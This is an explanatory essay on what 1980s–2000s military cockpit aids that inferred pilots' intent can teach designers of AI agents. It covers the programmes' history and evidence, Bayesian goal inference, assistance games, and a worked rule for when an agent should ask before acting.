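# What cockpit systems that inferred pilots' intent can teach designers of AI assistants

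## What were the cockpit aids that inferred intent, and why compare them with AI agents?

From the mid-1980s, armed forces in several countries funded experimental cockpit software designed to work out what a pilot was doing, then adjust the displays or take over part of the work. Engineers called the most ambitious of these aids associate systems. AI agents, which are language-model systems that use software tools to carry out requests, now do a related job. People give them short, incomplete instructions, and the agent must work out what they mean before it acts on a file, an account or a machine.

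*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, a 1999 paper by Miller and Matthew Hannen of Boeing, describes about two minutes of a helicopter reconnaissance mission. Two pilots are flying towards the area they mean to scout, with routes and passage points on their maps. When an unexpected enemy appears, the displays change without the crew asking. Threat icons and outlines of where the enemy can see and shoot replace the navigation symbols on the map. The map zooms in on the ground around the threat, while the other screens show a sensor page and flight instruments. Once the crew decides to attack, a weapons page replaces the copilot's flight page, again without a request.

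A sensor reading could trigger all this without any guess about what the pilots wanted. But sensors miss some threats, such as small-arms fire, so the software also tracked the crew's evasive turns, weapon movements and radio calls. From that pattern it could infer that the pilots were responding to a threat the sensors had missed. Working out a person's current goal or task from their actions, words and situation is called intent inference.

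In the newer case, a user might tell an AI agent with access to her files, "Clear out the old project folder." She may want everything in it deleted, everything archived, or only the duplicates removed, and two folders may fit the description. This is an underspecified request, an instruction that fits several goals calling for different actions. An agent that picks one reading and starts deleting has inferred her intent and acted on it, much as the helicopter's software did. The difference is that the helicopter's software inferred intent from the pilots' behaviour without any instruction, while the agent starts from an underspecified one.

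An associate system is a set of cockpit aids that share a model of the mission and the crew's tasks, take some initiative and generally follow the pilot's lead. Conventional cockpit automation, such as an autopilot or targeting computer, serves one function and takes no account of what the operator is trying to achieve. By Miller's definition, the aids in an associate system should together cover roughly the range of activities of a human expert, and should coordinate as tasks overlap. Designers chose the word "associate" over "drone", "assistant" and "coach" because they wanted a machine that could start an action, or even interrupt the human, while working towards the same goals.

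### The programmes, their costs and their dates

Miller and Dorneich (2006), in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, trace the idea to work by John Reising in 1978. Substantial funding came with the Strategic Computing Initiative of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. According to Good Science Project's history, *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA's director needed military uses to persuade Washington to approve a larger computing budget, and the Pilot's Associate, an aid for fighter pilots, became one of three. The programme was therefore partly a test bed, and *The Pilot's Associate* (1987) lists trying out speech processing and parallel computing among the programme's objectives.

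DARPA and the US Air Force jointly ran the Pilot's Associate programme. Lockheed led one team and McDonnell the other, and both teams used expert systems, which are programs that apply rules programmers write with specialists. *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes five parts: two that assessed the situation and the aircraft's condition, two that planned, and an interface to the pilot. In March 1988 Lockheed's version, running in a cockpit simulation, handled a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan, advised on evasive action and deployed flares. It took 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight. By 1991 each team had completed a full mission in simulation.

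The Air Force never fielded the system. Good Science Project blames gaps in the underlying technology, including trouble recognising certain manoeuvres. Parts of the system may have been reused in the F-22 fighter. Miller and Dorneich write that associate technologies were going into the aircraft, but their only reference is a 2004 ISX Corporation web page.

Sources disagree about how much the Pilot's Associate cost. Miller and Dorneich put the two development awards at about $40 million each. Good Science Project reports DARPA awards of $13.2 million to Lockheed and $8.8 million to McDonnell, and adds that each company was willing to cover half the cost of development. If DARPA paid the other half, the two efforts together cost about $44 million, so the $40 million figure may be the total for both awards. Later phases may also explain the gap.

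The start date of the Pilot's Associate programme is also slightly unclear. Miller and Dorneich give both 1985 and February 1986 within two paragraphs. Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992), the proceedings of a 1990 workshop sponsored by the American, British and German air forces, dates the programme's establishment to 1985. The October contents of Air & Space Forces Magazine (1985) also list an article on the Pilot's Associate by two Air Force officers, one of them John Retelle, who managed the programme at DARPA until 1987. The February 1986 date comes from Banks, the programme's chief engineer, and Lizza, its manager on the Air Force side. Good Science Project's account is consistent with both dates, since it says contractors carried out studies first and started building in 1986.

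The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, the source of the helicopter case above, went further. It was an aid for two-pilot attack and scout helicopters, and accounts agree that it cost about $80 million. The Army very probably awarded the contract in 1993, although Miller and Dorneich give the year as 1995. The contract number in Miller's acknowledgements contains the digits 93 where American defence contracts carry the fiscal year. Boeing (1998), announcing a first flight on 2 October 1998, described a 60-month development programme, which would have begun in autumn 1993. Miller and Dorneich's reference list also includes a magazine "update" on the programme from spring 1995, which suggests that work was already well under way.

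That first flight took place in a modified AH-64D Apache Longbow. The following July, Boeing showed the aircraft to the press and military leaders at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona (Boeing, 1999). By October, Boeing had reported more than 91 successful sorties in two months of testing there in a further release (Boeing, 1999). The figure shows that the system flew repeatedly in a real aircraft, but it comes from a prime contractor's press release that does not define "successful".

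Other countries had their own programmes. Measurements of the pilot's body and brain were central to the design of Britain's Cognitive Cockpit, whereas the American systems had relied mainly on the mission plan and the aircraft's capabilities. France had its Copilote Electronique, and researchers presented French work on the architecture of an electronic copilot at the 1990 workshop. In Germany, Reiner Onken and colleagues worked on a series of cockpit assistants. *The Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA)* describes a system meant to assess the crew's goals independently and detect the pilot's intent.

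Miller and Dorneich count more than 15 major programmes in at least five countries, which they conservatively estimate cost $240 million. They do not show how they reached that total, so it is hard to tell how much of it comes from the doubtful $40 million awards. Miller had spent 17 years on these technologies and worked on most of the programmes they describe, and the two call their analysis personal opinion. Their count is probably good enough to show the scale of the effort, but much of the surviving commentary on what it achieved comes from people who built the systems.

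### Why designers wanted inference

Modern cockpit screens can show many different pages, and a simpler design would have let pilots choose their own. In *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition*, Funk and Miller explain why the associate programmes had the system choose instead, drawing on Reinhard Oppermann's 1994 book *Adaptive User Support*. Oppermann distinguishes adaptable systems, which the user adjusts, from adaptive systems, which adjust themselves. He found that people with adaptable systems typically use only a small fraction of the options and put up with a poor set-up as a result. The usual explanation is the effort involved, since a person must either configure the system in the middle of the task or spend time beforehand learning how.

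A combat helicopter crew under fire has little attention left for changing pages. Bruce Tenney, who directed the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate for the Army, described the problem as a limit on how much information a pilot can absorb in a short time, however well the aircraft gathers it. Miller acknowledges that his team would give up some flexibility, and sometimes even some of the operator's autonomy, for faster reactions. This is a strong argument for inferring intent in a cockpit, and only part of it applies to the woman with the project folder. She too would rather not spell everything out, but she can usually spare ten seconds to answer a question.

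Real systems mixed the two designs. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate changed displays by itself, but pilots could use a settings page to switch off any automatic display behaviour before or during a flight.

Funk and Miller came to think that designers had to consider more than how much effort a system saved. They proposed that three things are linked: how well the system adapts to the situation, how much work the user does to manage it, and how often it does something the user did not expect. For a given degree of adaptation, a designer can reduce the user's work only by accepting more surprises, and vice versa. They count as a surprise any departure from what the user expected or wanted, even a technically correct one. A pilot who glances down and finds a different page still has to take in the change, even when it is the page she needed. They present this as a conceptual picture based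 on experience with two programmes, not on measurements.

It still describes typed requests fairly well. The woman could write three paragraphs saying which folder she means, which files matter and what should happen to the duplicates, or she could write her six words and accept the agent's interpretation. Most of what a designer of AI agents has to decide is how much the user should spell out and how much the agent should infer.

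### The Office Assistant, and a gap between two research communities

The comparison between cockpit aids and office software is older than AI agents. Miller and Dorneich call Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated helper known as Clippy, the largest and most fully deployed associate system up to that time. Microsoft developed it with its own money through the Lumiere project, in which Eric Horvitz and colleagues built probabilistic models to infer what software users were trying to do and what help they needed. The goals resembled those of the cockpit programmes, and Miller and Dorneich judged that many of the methods did too. Yet they report "little or no explicit interchange" between Microsoft's project and researchers in the associate tradition.

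That last claim comes from people in only one of the two communities, recalling their own field, so it cannot settle whether ideas passed informally between them. If it is roughly right, two groups with different users and funders arrived at similar designs more or less separately. This is some reason to think that the problem itself leads designers to similar solutions, and that a comparison with AI agents is more than a loose analogy. It also suggests that one community's experience can easily fail to reach another that needs it.

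The cockpit programmes worked mostly on systems for trained professionals on heavily rehearsed missions, whereas office workers have no mission plan. How much this difference matters depends on which aspects one compares, and three stand out.

### Uncertainty, confirmation and authority

Any system that infers intent will sometimes be wrong, so its designers must decide how good a guess has to be before the system acts. Evasive flying can mean that a crew is under attack, or that the pilots intend to slip past and carry on. An instruction to an AI agent to "clear out" files can mean delete them or archive them. Cockpit engineers dealt with this uncertainty in practice, working with rules, sensors and the limits of pilots' patience. Theorists have since studied it in assistance games, which are formal models in which a machine shares a person's objective but must learn that objective from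 what the person says and does.

Confirmation is the exchange between the person and the system before the system acts. It takes two forms that are easy to confuse. A clarifying question is about what the user wants, such as "Do you mean the folder from 2023 or the one from 2024?" An approval prompt is a request to permit one specific action, such as "Delete these 212 files?" A person can approve an action without noticing that the system has misunderstood what they want. The helicopter designers planned for pilots to set approval task by task. For example, pilots could let the automation prepare a report on an enemy sighting subject to the copilot's approval, or let it handle the report on its own.

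Authority is what a system is permitted to do, which is separate from what it believes the user wants. An agent might correctly infer that the woman wants more disk space and still lack the authority to empty a colleague's folder to get it. In the cockpit programmes, pilots usually gave permission on the ground before a mission, for defined kinds of behaviour. This was called pre-authorisation. Boeing said in an October 1999 release that the pilot stayed in charge and could accept or reject any suggested action, but also that the system could initiate actions on contact with the enemy. An action already under way is harder to refuse than a suggestion. Audiences had raised concerns about control long before the helicopter flew. In April 1987, US Air Force speakers at meetings in London and Swansea described sharing work between a pilot and an "electronic crewmember". People at both meetings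 asked whether the pilot would always be in charge, and some asked why the aircraft needed a pilot at all.

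## How did the cockpit aids infer intent, and how well did they work?

The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate inferred what its crew was doing mainly by tracking a mission plan and detecting departures from it. Engineers gave the software descriptions of essentially every task a crew could perform and the different ways to do each one. Before takeoff, designers arranged those tasks to match the mission plan. This produced the task network, a running model of which crew tasks were active, expected or completed.

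### How the task network kept up with the crew

Every task in the network had conditions for starting and ending, which either the pilots' actions or changes in the outside world could meet. The software checked these conditions against a separate Context Model, which held the latest estimate of the state of the aircraft and its surroundings. If the plan was to fly to an area and then scout it, arriving there might end the flying task and start the scouting task without the crew having to report its progress.

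This bookkeeping is enough as long as the crew keeps to the plan. But Miller calls the Army's attack and scout mission one of the most flexible in the military, and a crew that runs into something unexpected may drop the plan within seconds. The Crew Intent Estimator handled such departures. It compared the pilots' actions and outside events with the plans in the network, using stored information about each action's purpose and side effects. Side effects matter because a turn to avoid a hill also changes the helicopter's heading, which does not mean that the crew has picked another route. If the estimator inferred that the crew was pursuing a different goal, it revised the network to show the new tasks.

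The estimator recognised goals by matching behaviour to templates, patterns of action that engineers associate in advance with particular tasks. Miller's paper does not specify how close a match had to be, and it refers readers to a 1997 account of the mechanism by Andes, in *Assuring Human-Centeredness in Intelligent Rotorcraft Cockpits*.

The paper's worked example is "actions on contact", the task a crew takes up when it meets an unexpected enemy. The plan for the reconnaissance mission does not include this task, so the task stays inactive in the network while the helicopter flies towards its area. If the sensors detect an unexpected enemy, the detection meets the task's starting condition, and the task becomes active before the software has inferred anything about the crew.

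When the sensors miss a threat, as they may with small-arms fire, the estimator has to infer the task from what the pilots do. Their swerves, weapon movements and radio calls could each have another explanation, but together they fit the template for actions on contact, so the estimator activates that task. This does not locate the shooter, so the map may show no threat icon, but the software can still display the pages needed for the task.

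In this case, the smaller tasks within actions on contact were a manoeuvre to make the helicopter harder to detect, a sensor scan to find out more about the threat, and a "spot report" to pass the information on. If the crew decided to fight, the estimator was supposed to recognise that too and activate an attack task, which had steps for choosing a position, selecting weapons, engaging the targets and assessing the damage. When the developers tested the system in early 1998, they had built intent estimation only for actions on contact, and had designed but not yet built the part that would infer an intent to attack.

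Whenever the set of active tasks changed, the software recalculated what the cockpit should show. It first assigned each task, choosing among divisions of labour that the pilots had approved in advance. It then took a ranked list of the information each pilot needed and matched the items to symbols, sounds and screens. It scored this arrangement on each pilot's estimated workload and on drawbacks such as a missing item or a layout the pilot would not expect. It looked for an arrangement with a better score while time allowed, then used the best it had found.

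Most of these recalculations changed nothing the crew could see. A wrong inference therefore did not always matter, since two tasks may call for much the same pages. For the same reason, pilots could not judge very well from their displays how good the inferences were.

The method depends on someone having described the crew's tasks beforehand. This was reasonable in the Army, which works out its procedures in detail and drills its pilots in them. Miller and Dorneich report that an explicit task model also gave engineers and pilots a common language during development and made the system cheaper to revise when tactics changed. But template matching can recognise only the tasks that have templates. Most of the associate programmes discussed adding an ability to learn, but few had the money to build it. One exception was the Learning System for Pilot Aiding, whose designers intended it to learn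 new plans from examples of pilots' behaviour.

### Deduction, mistakes and probabilities

The earlier Pilot's Associate also relied on deduction, for which Miller and Dorneich cite a 1985 paper by N. D. Geddes on using scripts and plans to infer intent. In *A Performance Modelling Approach to Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, McCoy and Boys propose a design for the part of the Pilot's Associate that would infer intent. They started from models that engineers already used to predict what a pilot would do. In these models, a situation makes demands on the pilot, who ranks them, forms a plan, picks a procedure and acts. Their subsystem would work backwards from an observed action to infer the procedure, then the plan, then the goals and demands behind it, and finally the situation that prompted them. Suppose a pilot opens the systems menu shortly after signs of engine trouble that he would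 have noticed. The software could conclude that he wants the detailed engine page, which it could not tell from the menu selection alone.

Working backwards like this assumes that the pilot meant to do what he did, but pilots make mistakes. McCoy and Boys give three possible explanations for a mismatch between the software's prediction and the pilot's action: the software's model of his goals may be wrong, he may have left out a step, or he may lack critical information. In the first case the software should change its model. In the second it should point out the missed step, and in the third it should supply the information.

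*Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) describes how CAMA, a German assistant for military transport pilots, distinguished errors from intentional changes. CAMA compared the pilot's behaviour with two models, one based on handbooks and air traffic regulations and the other adapted to the individual pilot's habits. When the pilot departed from what these models predicted, CAMA used the mission objectives and the goals of the flight plan to classify the departure as an error or an intention. If it classified the departure as an error, it issued a warning and proposed a correction. If it classified the departure as intentional, it adjusted its own plan to match, so the pilot did not have to explain the change.

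CAMA could mistake a deliberate change for an error and give the pilot an unnecessary warning, which is annoying but easy to notice. It could also mistake an error for a deliberate change, in which case it would adjust its plan to fit the error and give no warning. The second failure seems worse because the pilot loses the protection when he needs it. An AI agent faces a similar problem when a user types the wrong folder name. The more readily the agent assumes that she meant what she typed, the less likely it is to catch the slip.

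Eric Horvitz, who later worked on the research behind Microsoft's Office Assistant, helped to build a prototype that handled uncertainty more explicitly. *Conceptual Design of Goal Understanding Systems* (Cooper, Horvitz and Curry, 1988), a technical memorandum for NASA's Ames Research Center, reviews logical and probabilistic methods for inferring a pilot's main goal. The prototype kept a probability for each of three competing goals. It started from how likely each goal was in the current phase of flight, then revised the probabilities as evidence came in from the pilot's actions, air traffic control or radar. To show how evidence shifted the probabilities, the memorandum compares two runs that were identical except that one included two extra observations in neighbouring time periods.

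The rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence is Bayes' theorem:

P(goal | evidence) = P(evidence | goal) × P(goal) / P(evidence)

The left-hand side is the probability that the pilot has the goal, given the evidence. On the right, P(goal) is the probability of the goal before seeing the evidence, P(evidence | goal) is how likely the evidence would be if the pilot had that goal, and P(evidence) is how likely the evidence is overall.

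Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance the helicopter's crew is responding to an enemy and an 80% chance it is just flying on. Crews make a sharp turn 60% of the time when responding and 10% of the time when flying on. After a sharp turn, the probability that the crew is responding rises to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08), or 60%. If the crew then swings its weapons round, which crews do 50% of the time when responding and 10% of the time when flying on, the probability rises to about 88%. The second step assumes that the two clues are independent once the crew's goal is known. If crews tend to swing their weapons whenever they turn, the calculation counts much the same evidence twice and the 88% is too high.

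The advantage of this approach is that the software still has a probability for the less likely goal. A designer could let it change a map symbol at 60% and require far more certainty before it did anything hard to reverse. But the probabilities are hard to obtain, because somebody has to estimate how often crews swerve for other reasons. The two approaches also overlapped somewhat, since McCoy and Boys suggested that the software's confidence in a procedure might be expressed as a probability. The example runs that Cooper and colleagues present show how such a system would behave, but not how often it would identify a real pilot's goal correctly.

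### What the 1998 simulation measured

The most detailed evidence about how the helicopter system worked in use comes from tests in Boeing's full-mission simulator in Mesa, Arizona, in February and March 1998. Four crews of two pilots took part, and each crew trained and flew together as it would in the field. Over two weeks, pilots averaged 10.8 hours of training in the simulator and 13.9 hours in a classroom. To make the missions realistic, the developers projected the outside view onto a dome, had people play the command post, the friendly artillery and up to three accompanying aircraft, and changed the crews' orders during missions.

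Each crew flew 14 part-mission flights of 20 to 50 minutes, designed to exercise particular functions. The developers accepted that some of these would be fragmentary or unrealistic. Each crew also flew four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes, in which it could pursue its commander's objectives however it liked. The crews flew 72 flights in all, half of each kind with the associate and half without it.

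The helicopter had the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment in both conditions. This was sensible, because comparing the new cockpit with an old one would have mixed the associate's benefits with those of better sensors. The developers also balanced the missions for complexity and varied the order of the two conditions so that practice would not favour either one. Pilots filled in a questionnaire after the last full mission in each condition.

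In the questionnaire, pilots rated four display behaviours on a scale from 1 to 5: choosing pages, choosing symbols, positioning pop-up windows, and panning and zooming the map. The developers had decided beforehand that an average of 3.5 would be satisfactory, and three of the four behaviours met that standard. Window positioning and the map's panning and zooming were on the list of improvements to make before the flight tests. On average, pilots said they corrected or overrode the displays somewhere between "seldom" and "now and then", and found them almost always predictable. These pilots seem to have noticed few surprises, although Funk and Miller argue that less work for the user means more of them. The pilots' nearly 25 hours of training probably helped.

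To assess intent estimation, pilots rated how often the system activated the "actions on contact" task when it should have. The average was 4.15, where 4 meant "frequently". They also rated how often it activated the task when they intended to carry on past the threat, and the average was 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then". These ratings are pilots' impressions, so they can't be converted into percentages of correct or false activations. To calculate those percentages, the developers would have needed to log every time a crew responded to a threat or chose not to, and compare the log with what the software did.

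The ratings also don't separate the estimator's performance from that of the sensors. Actions on contact could start because the sensors had detected an enemy or because the estimator had recognised the crew's behaviour. Pilots rated whether the task started when the crew's intent or the mission context made it appropriate, but they would not necessarily have known whether the sensors or the estimator had triggered it. Good sensors alone could therefore have produced a fairly high score. Some of the false activations may also have come from the sensor rule, since an unexpected enemy triggers the task even if the crew means to slip past. Miller gives no separate result for threats that the sensors missed, where the inference matters most.

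One planned fix was for deliberate attacks, in which the crew has set out to find the enemy. A sudden switch to the displays for an unexpected encounter would get in the crew's way, so the developers meant to block the switch during deliberate attacks or make the software better at telling the two intentions apart.

Miller concludes that an aid does not need to track intent perfectly for pilots to accept it. The ratings support this, at least for mistakes like a false activation of actions on contact, which changed some screens that a pilot could change back. He suggests that the system's predictability and a small display of the tasks it had inferred may have made pilots more tolerant, but this is a guess, because the test did not vary either one.

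### Did the associate make the work easier?

The study's strongest results are on workload. The developers measured it with the Task Load Index (TLX), a standard questionnaire on which people rate how demanding they found a task. Scores averaged 57 without the associate and 46 with it, a statistically significant difference (F(1,6) = 11.5, p < 0.05). Pilots and copilots did not differ significantly.

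Among the ratings for separate kinds of demand, time pressure fell from 62 to 46, effort from 63 to 49, and physical demand from 54 to 40. Mental demand also fell significantly. Frustration fell less, and the drop was not quite significant. These results fit the purpose of the design, which was to spare a busy crew from searching for pages and pressing buttons.

Still, the study had only eight pilots, who flew in pairs. A mission that went badly would probably raise both pilots' scores, so the study has closer to four independent cases than eight. The pilots also knew when they were flying with the associate, and the people who built it ran the evaluation. An 11-point fall remains plausible, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

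It is less clear whether the crews performed better. Pilots rated their effectiveness in four types of mission task more than half a point higher on average with the associate, on the five-point scale. But their ratings on the TLX item about their own performance showed no significant difference. Miller suggests this is because pilots may judge themselves against what they could reasonably have achieved with the cockpit they had. If he is right, self-ratings are a poor measure of whether the associate improved performance, and the higher effectiveness scores should also be treated with some caution.

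All eight pilots left every display behaviour on throughout their full missions, although the settings page had options to turn each one off. This probably shows that no behaviour was bad enough to be worth turning off. It also gives some support to Miller's reading of it as a sign of trust, because what people choose to use is often better evidence than what they say about it. But the behaviours were on by default, and Oppermann had found that people leave most such options unused. The pilots were also taking part in a test of the associate, which gave them an obvious reason not to disable it.

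The study provides even less evidence of how much intent inference contributed to these benefits. Besides the Crew Intent Estimator, the associate added software for assessing the battlefield and the helicopter's condition, and six planners for routes, survival, communications, sensors, attack and reconnaissance. Any of these could have reduced a pilot's workload. Many of the display changes also didn't require inferring intent, because the task network could follow the mission plan and react to sensor readings without the estimator. To measure the estimator's contribution, the developers would have needed a third condition, with the associate running but the estimator switched off.

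The version they tested was also incomplete. Time and money had run short, so the simulation left out the automatic division of tasks between the pilots and the software. The 1998 results therefore don't show whether the full design would have saved the crew more work or irritated them in ways that changing displays did not.

### Later tests and the German assistants

The developers were still analysing the simulation's objective performance data when Miller's paper appeared in early 1999, and the paper promised a later report. Benes and Robertson, both of Boeing, presented *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate Test Approach and Results for Boeing Simulation* at the helicopter industry's 55th annual forum. Robertson presented a paper on the flight demonstration at the next forum, in May 2000. Objective results are most likely in those two papers.

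Miller and Dorneich wrote in 2006 that associate systems had been shown to improve human performance and reduce workload, citing as an example work that Miller and Hannen published in 1999. The 1999 conference paper supports the workload claim reasonably well, but its only evidence of better performance is the pilots' own estimates.

Boeing (1998) expected flight testing to take six months, while Miller and Dorneich describe a twelve-month series. The two months at Yuma could have been the last part of that series. Boeing's count of sorties at Yuma does not measure how often the software recognised what the crew was doing.

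The year after the Yuma tests, Lopez reported in *Flight International* that the Army wanted to install the associate on a batch of 218 Apaches from 2007. Boeing also intended to use it in the ground control station for an unmanned combat aircraft, where it would help an operator plan routes and missions. Boeing's plan suggests that the system appealed partly because of its planning software, which would have been useful to buyers who had no interest in intent inference.

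The German systems also flew on a real aircraft. *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA* (Onken, 1999) reports extensive simulator testing of both assistants and successful flights of the older one, CASSY, on ATTAS, a research aircraft of the German aerospace centre DLR. CAMA flew on the same aircraft in March 2000, with experienced German Air Force transport pilots as the test subjects.

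Before that, in November 1997 and May 1998, ten transport pilots had tried CAMA in a simulator. Each flew a full transport mission three times, with busy airspace, bad weather, a low-level flight past anti-aircraft missile sites, a drop, and mid-flight changes of route and destination. Pilots rated CAMA on a scale from 1 to 7, with 1 the best score. According to Lenz and Onken, the pilots judged that it improved flight safety, mission efficiency and the chance of survival. They also rated whether they had always understood CAMA's actions and whether it had made them aware of their own mistakes.

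The question about mistakes comes closest to testing how well CAMA distinguished errors from intentions, but it covers only the errors that CAMA pointed out. A pilot would have had trouble noticing a slip that CAMA had classified as a change of plan. Lenz and Onken don't report how often CAMA classified departures correctly, and they describe no comparison flights without it. They do mention a separate, more objective analysis using eye tracking, and they recorded CAMA's internal states during the flights in 2000 for later replay. Someone could use recordings like these to check each classification against what the pilot had meant to do. Work on the classification went back at least to T. Wittig's 1994 doctoral thesis on recognising pilots' intentions and errors by machine.

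Accuracy figures are also hard to find for the Pilot's Associate, and Miller and Dorneich's retrospective gives none. Good Science Project reports that the system had trouble recognising certain manoeuvres, but not how much trouble. The cockpit programmes therefore offer decent evidence that trained pilots would accept an aid that inferred their intent and sometimes got it wrong, but much less evidence of how often it was wrong.

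### More recent work on recognising pilots' plans

Researchers are still working on how to infer pilots' intent, and they now tend to account for uncertainty from the start. *Towards Intelligent Companion Systems in General Aviation* (Jamakatel, Bercher and colleagues, 2023) presents a plan recogniser for pilots of ultralight aircraft. Like the Army's task network, the recogniser uses expert knowledge of how large tasks break down into smaller ones to work out which plan the pilot's actions belong to. Unlike that network, it attaches a degree of belief to each plan, because the software can only estimate what the pilot has done. After testing it on data from people flying with the system, the researchers called it reliable enough to supply an assistant with context and fast enough to run in real time.

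Grace used a more statistical method in *Intent Recognition on Fixed-Wing Aircraft*, with human subjects in a flight simulator. The method uses a library of standard manoeuvres and a hidden Markov model, which treats the pilot's manoeuvre as something the software cannot observe directly. The model combines how likely one manoeuvre is to follow another with how well each explains the observations. An algorithm then finds the most probable flight path. The method is similar to the 1988 NASA prototype, but it infers a flight path and gives less information about why the pilot is taking it.

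Axel Schulte, who co-wrote the ultralight study, had helped to evaluate CAMA in the 1990s. In *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance* (2023), Künzel and Schulte address a weakness of assistants that depend on a prepared mission plan. Events in a helicopter mission flown alongside unmanned aircraft can make the plan useless, and the assistant can then no longer help. They propose software that works out for itself what sequence of actions a pilot might be following, while allowing for uncertainty about how the mission will unfold. Such a system could in principle recognise a plan for which nobody had written a template, though someone would still have to describe the possible goals and actions. The 2023 paper presented only a concept, with experiments on pilots still to come, and the two published another paper on the system in 2024.

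## When should an assistant ask instead of acting on its best guess?

When a plan recogniser estimates an 80% probability that a pilot has a certain goal, the software could change the display, wait for more evidence or ask. The right choice depends on that probability, how much harm a mistake would do, and what the pilot would lose by stopping to answer. Cockpit engineers made these judgements case by case. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provided a general framework for them, and researchers now call its model an assistance game.

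### One reward, and only one player who knows it

An assistance game has two players, a person and a machine, that receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ (theta), which represents what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible value of θ, and the person also knows this prior.

Formally, the game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule for how likely each next state is after a given pair of actions. It also has a set Θ of possible values of θ, a prior over starting states and values of θ, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The reward function is R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the current state, aᴴ is the person's action and aᴿ is the machine's. In each round, both players see the state, choose their actions and then see what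 the other did. An optimal solution is a pair of strategies with the highest expected total reward.

In the game, the machine's objective is always to get the person what she wants, and it only has to learn what that is. It shares her reward without taking on her tastes. If she reaches for coffee every morning, the machine should learn to get coffee for her, not to want coffee for itself. Researchers later used a variant, the off-switch game, to study whether uncertainty about what a person wants would give a machine a reason to let her switch it off.

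Because both players gain when the machine learns θ, the person has a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The person makes two items while the machine watches, then the machine makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, a person working alone would make two staples, because they are worth slightly more. A machine designed on the assumption that she works this way would infer only that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the machine can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. In the optimal solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

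Designers of the cockpit aids could not expect pilots to do much deliberate teaching. A pilot under fire swerves to avoid being hit, and any information the software gets from the swerve is a by-product. A user who types an instruction to an AI agent is at least trying to communicate with it.

### How the machine updates its belief

As the person acts, the machine revises its belief with Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the 1988 NASA prototype. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, write the update for an assistant that converses with its user:

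bₜ(θ) ∝ bₜ₋₁(θ) × π(aₜ | sₜ₋₁, θ)

Here bₜ(θ) is the probability the machine assigns to the goal θ after the user's latest action, and bₜ₋₁(θ) is the probability it assigned before. The action, which may be a message, is aₜ, and sₜ₋₁ is the situation in which the user took it, including the conversation so far. The user model, π(aₜ | sₜ₋₁, θ), is the probability that a person with goal θ would act this way in this situation. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". For each possible goal, the machine multiplies π(aₜ | sₜ₋₁, θ) by bₜ₋₁(θ), then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

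The woman who wrote "Clear out the old project folder" might want the files deleted or archived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the people in her position want deletion and half want an archive. Of those who want deletion, 60% would write "clear out", and the rest would use a more specific word, such as "delete". Of those who want an archive, only 15% would write "clear out". So 30% of the whole group would write "clear out" and want deletion, while 7.5% would write it and want an archive. The probability that she wants deletion is therefore 0.30 / 0.375, or 80%.

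The machine does not need to record how it reached this belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal solution in which both players' choices depend only on the current state, the machine's belief and θ, which the person knows.

### The ask-or-act rule

The simplest rule for using such a belief needs four quantities. The machine's best guess about the goal is right with probability p. The right action is worth V, and a wrong action is worth L less. Asking reduces the value of the outcome by c, which covers the user's time and any harm from the delay. The rule assumes that the user's answer always reveals the goal.

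If the machine acts at once, the expected result is p × V + (1 − p) × (V − L), which simplifies to V − (1 − p) × L. If it asks first, it takes the right action for certain, and the result is V − c. Asking is therefore better when

(1 − p) × L > c

The left-hand side is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the loss it would cause. This product is the question's value of information, or how much the expected result improves if the user answers before the machine acts.

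In the folder case p is 0.8. Let the right action be worth 10 and let a question cost 1. If the agent permanently deletes files that she wanted to archive, the result might be worth −30, which makes L equal to 40. Acting yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2, and asking yields 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent should ask. A change in either L or c can reverse the decision:

| Situation | Wrong action is worth | Asking costs | Acting yields | Asking yields | Better choice | Ask if p is below |
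|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion is permanent | −30 | 1 | 2 | 9 | Ask | 97.5% |
| She can easily restore the files | 7 | 1 | 9.4 | 9 | Act | 66.7% |
| Deletion is permanent and the job is urgent | −30 | 10 | 2 | 0 | Act | 75% |

In the second situation, she can easily undo a mistake by restoring the files. In the third, waiting for her answer could do damage, because the disk may be about to fill up and stop something she needs.

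Rearranging the rule gives a threshold for p of 1 − c/L, which the last column shows. Because p is 80% in all three situations, no single threshold can get every decision right. An agent told to ask whenever its confidence is below 90% would get the first decision right and the other two wrong. With a threshold of 70%, it would get the last two right but delete files that it should have asked about. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make the same criticism of assistants that keep asking until their uncertainty falls to a set level.

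Weighing downsides in this way is older than assistance games. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) combined probability and decision theory with goal recognition in LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings.

The result in the second situation depends heavily on the woman noticing the mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she doesn't notice until it is too late to restore the files. The wrong action is then worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (−30) = 3.3 on average. This lowers the average value of acting to 8.66, so asking is better again at 9. With these numbers, she would have to notice about 95% of the time for acting first to be the better choice. A designer who relies on an undo button is therefore making a fairly strong assumption about how carefully people check.

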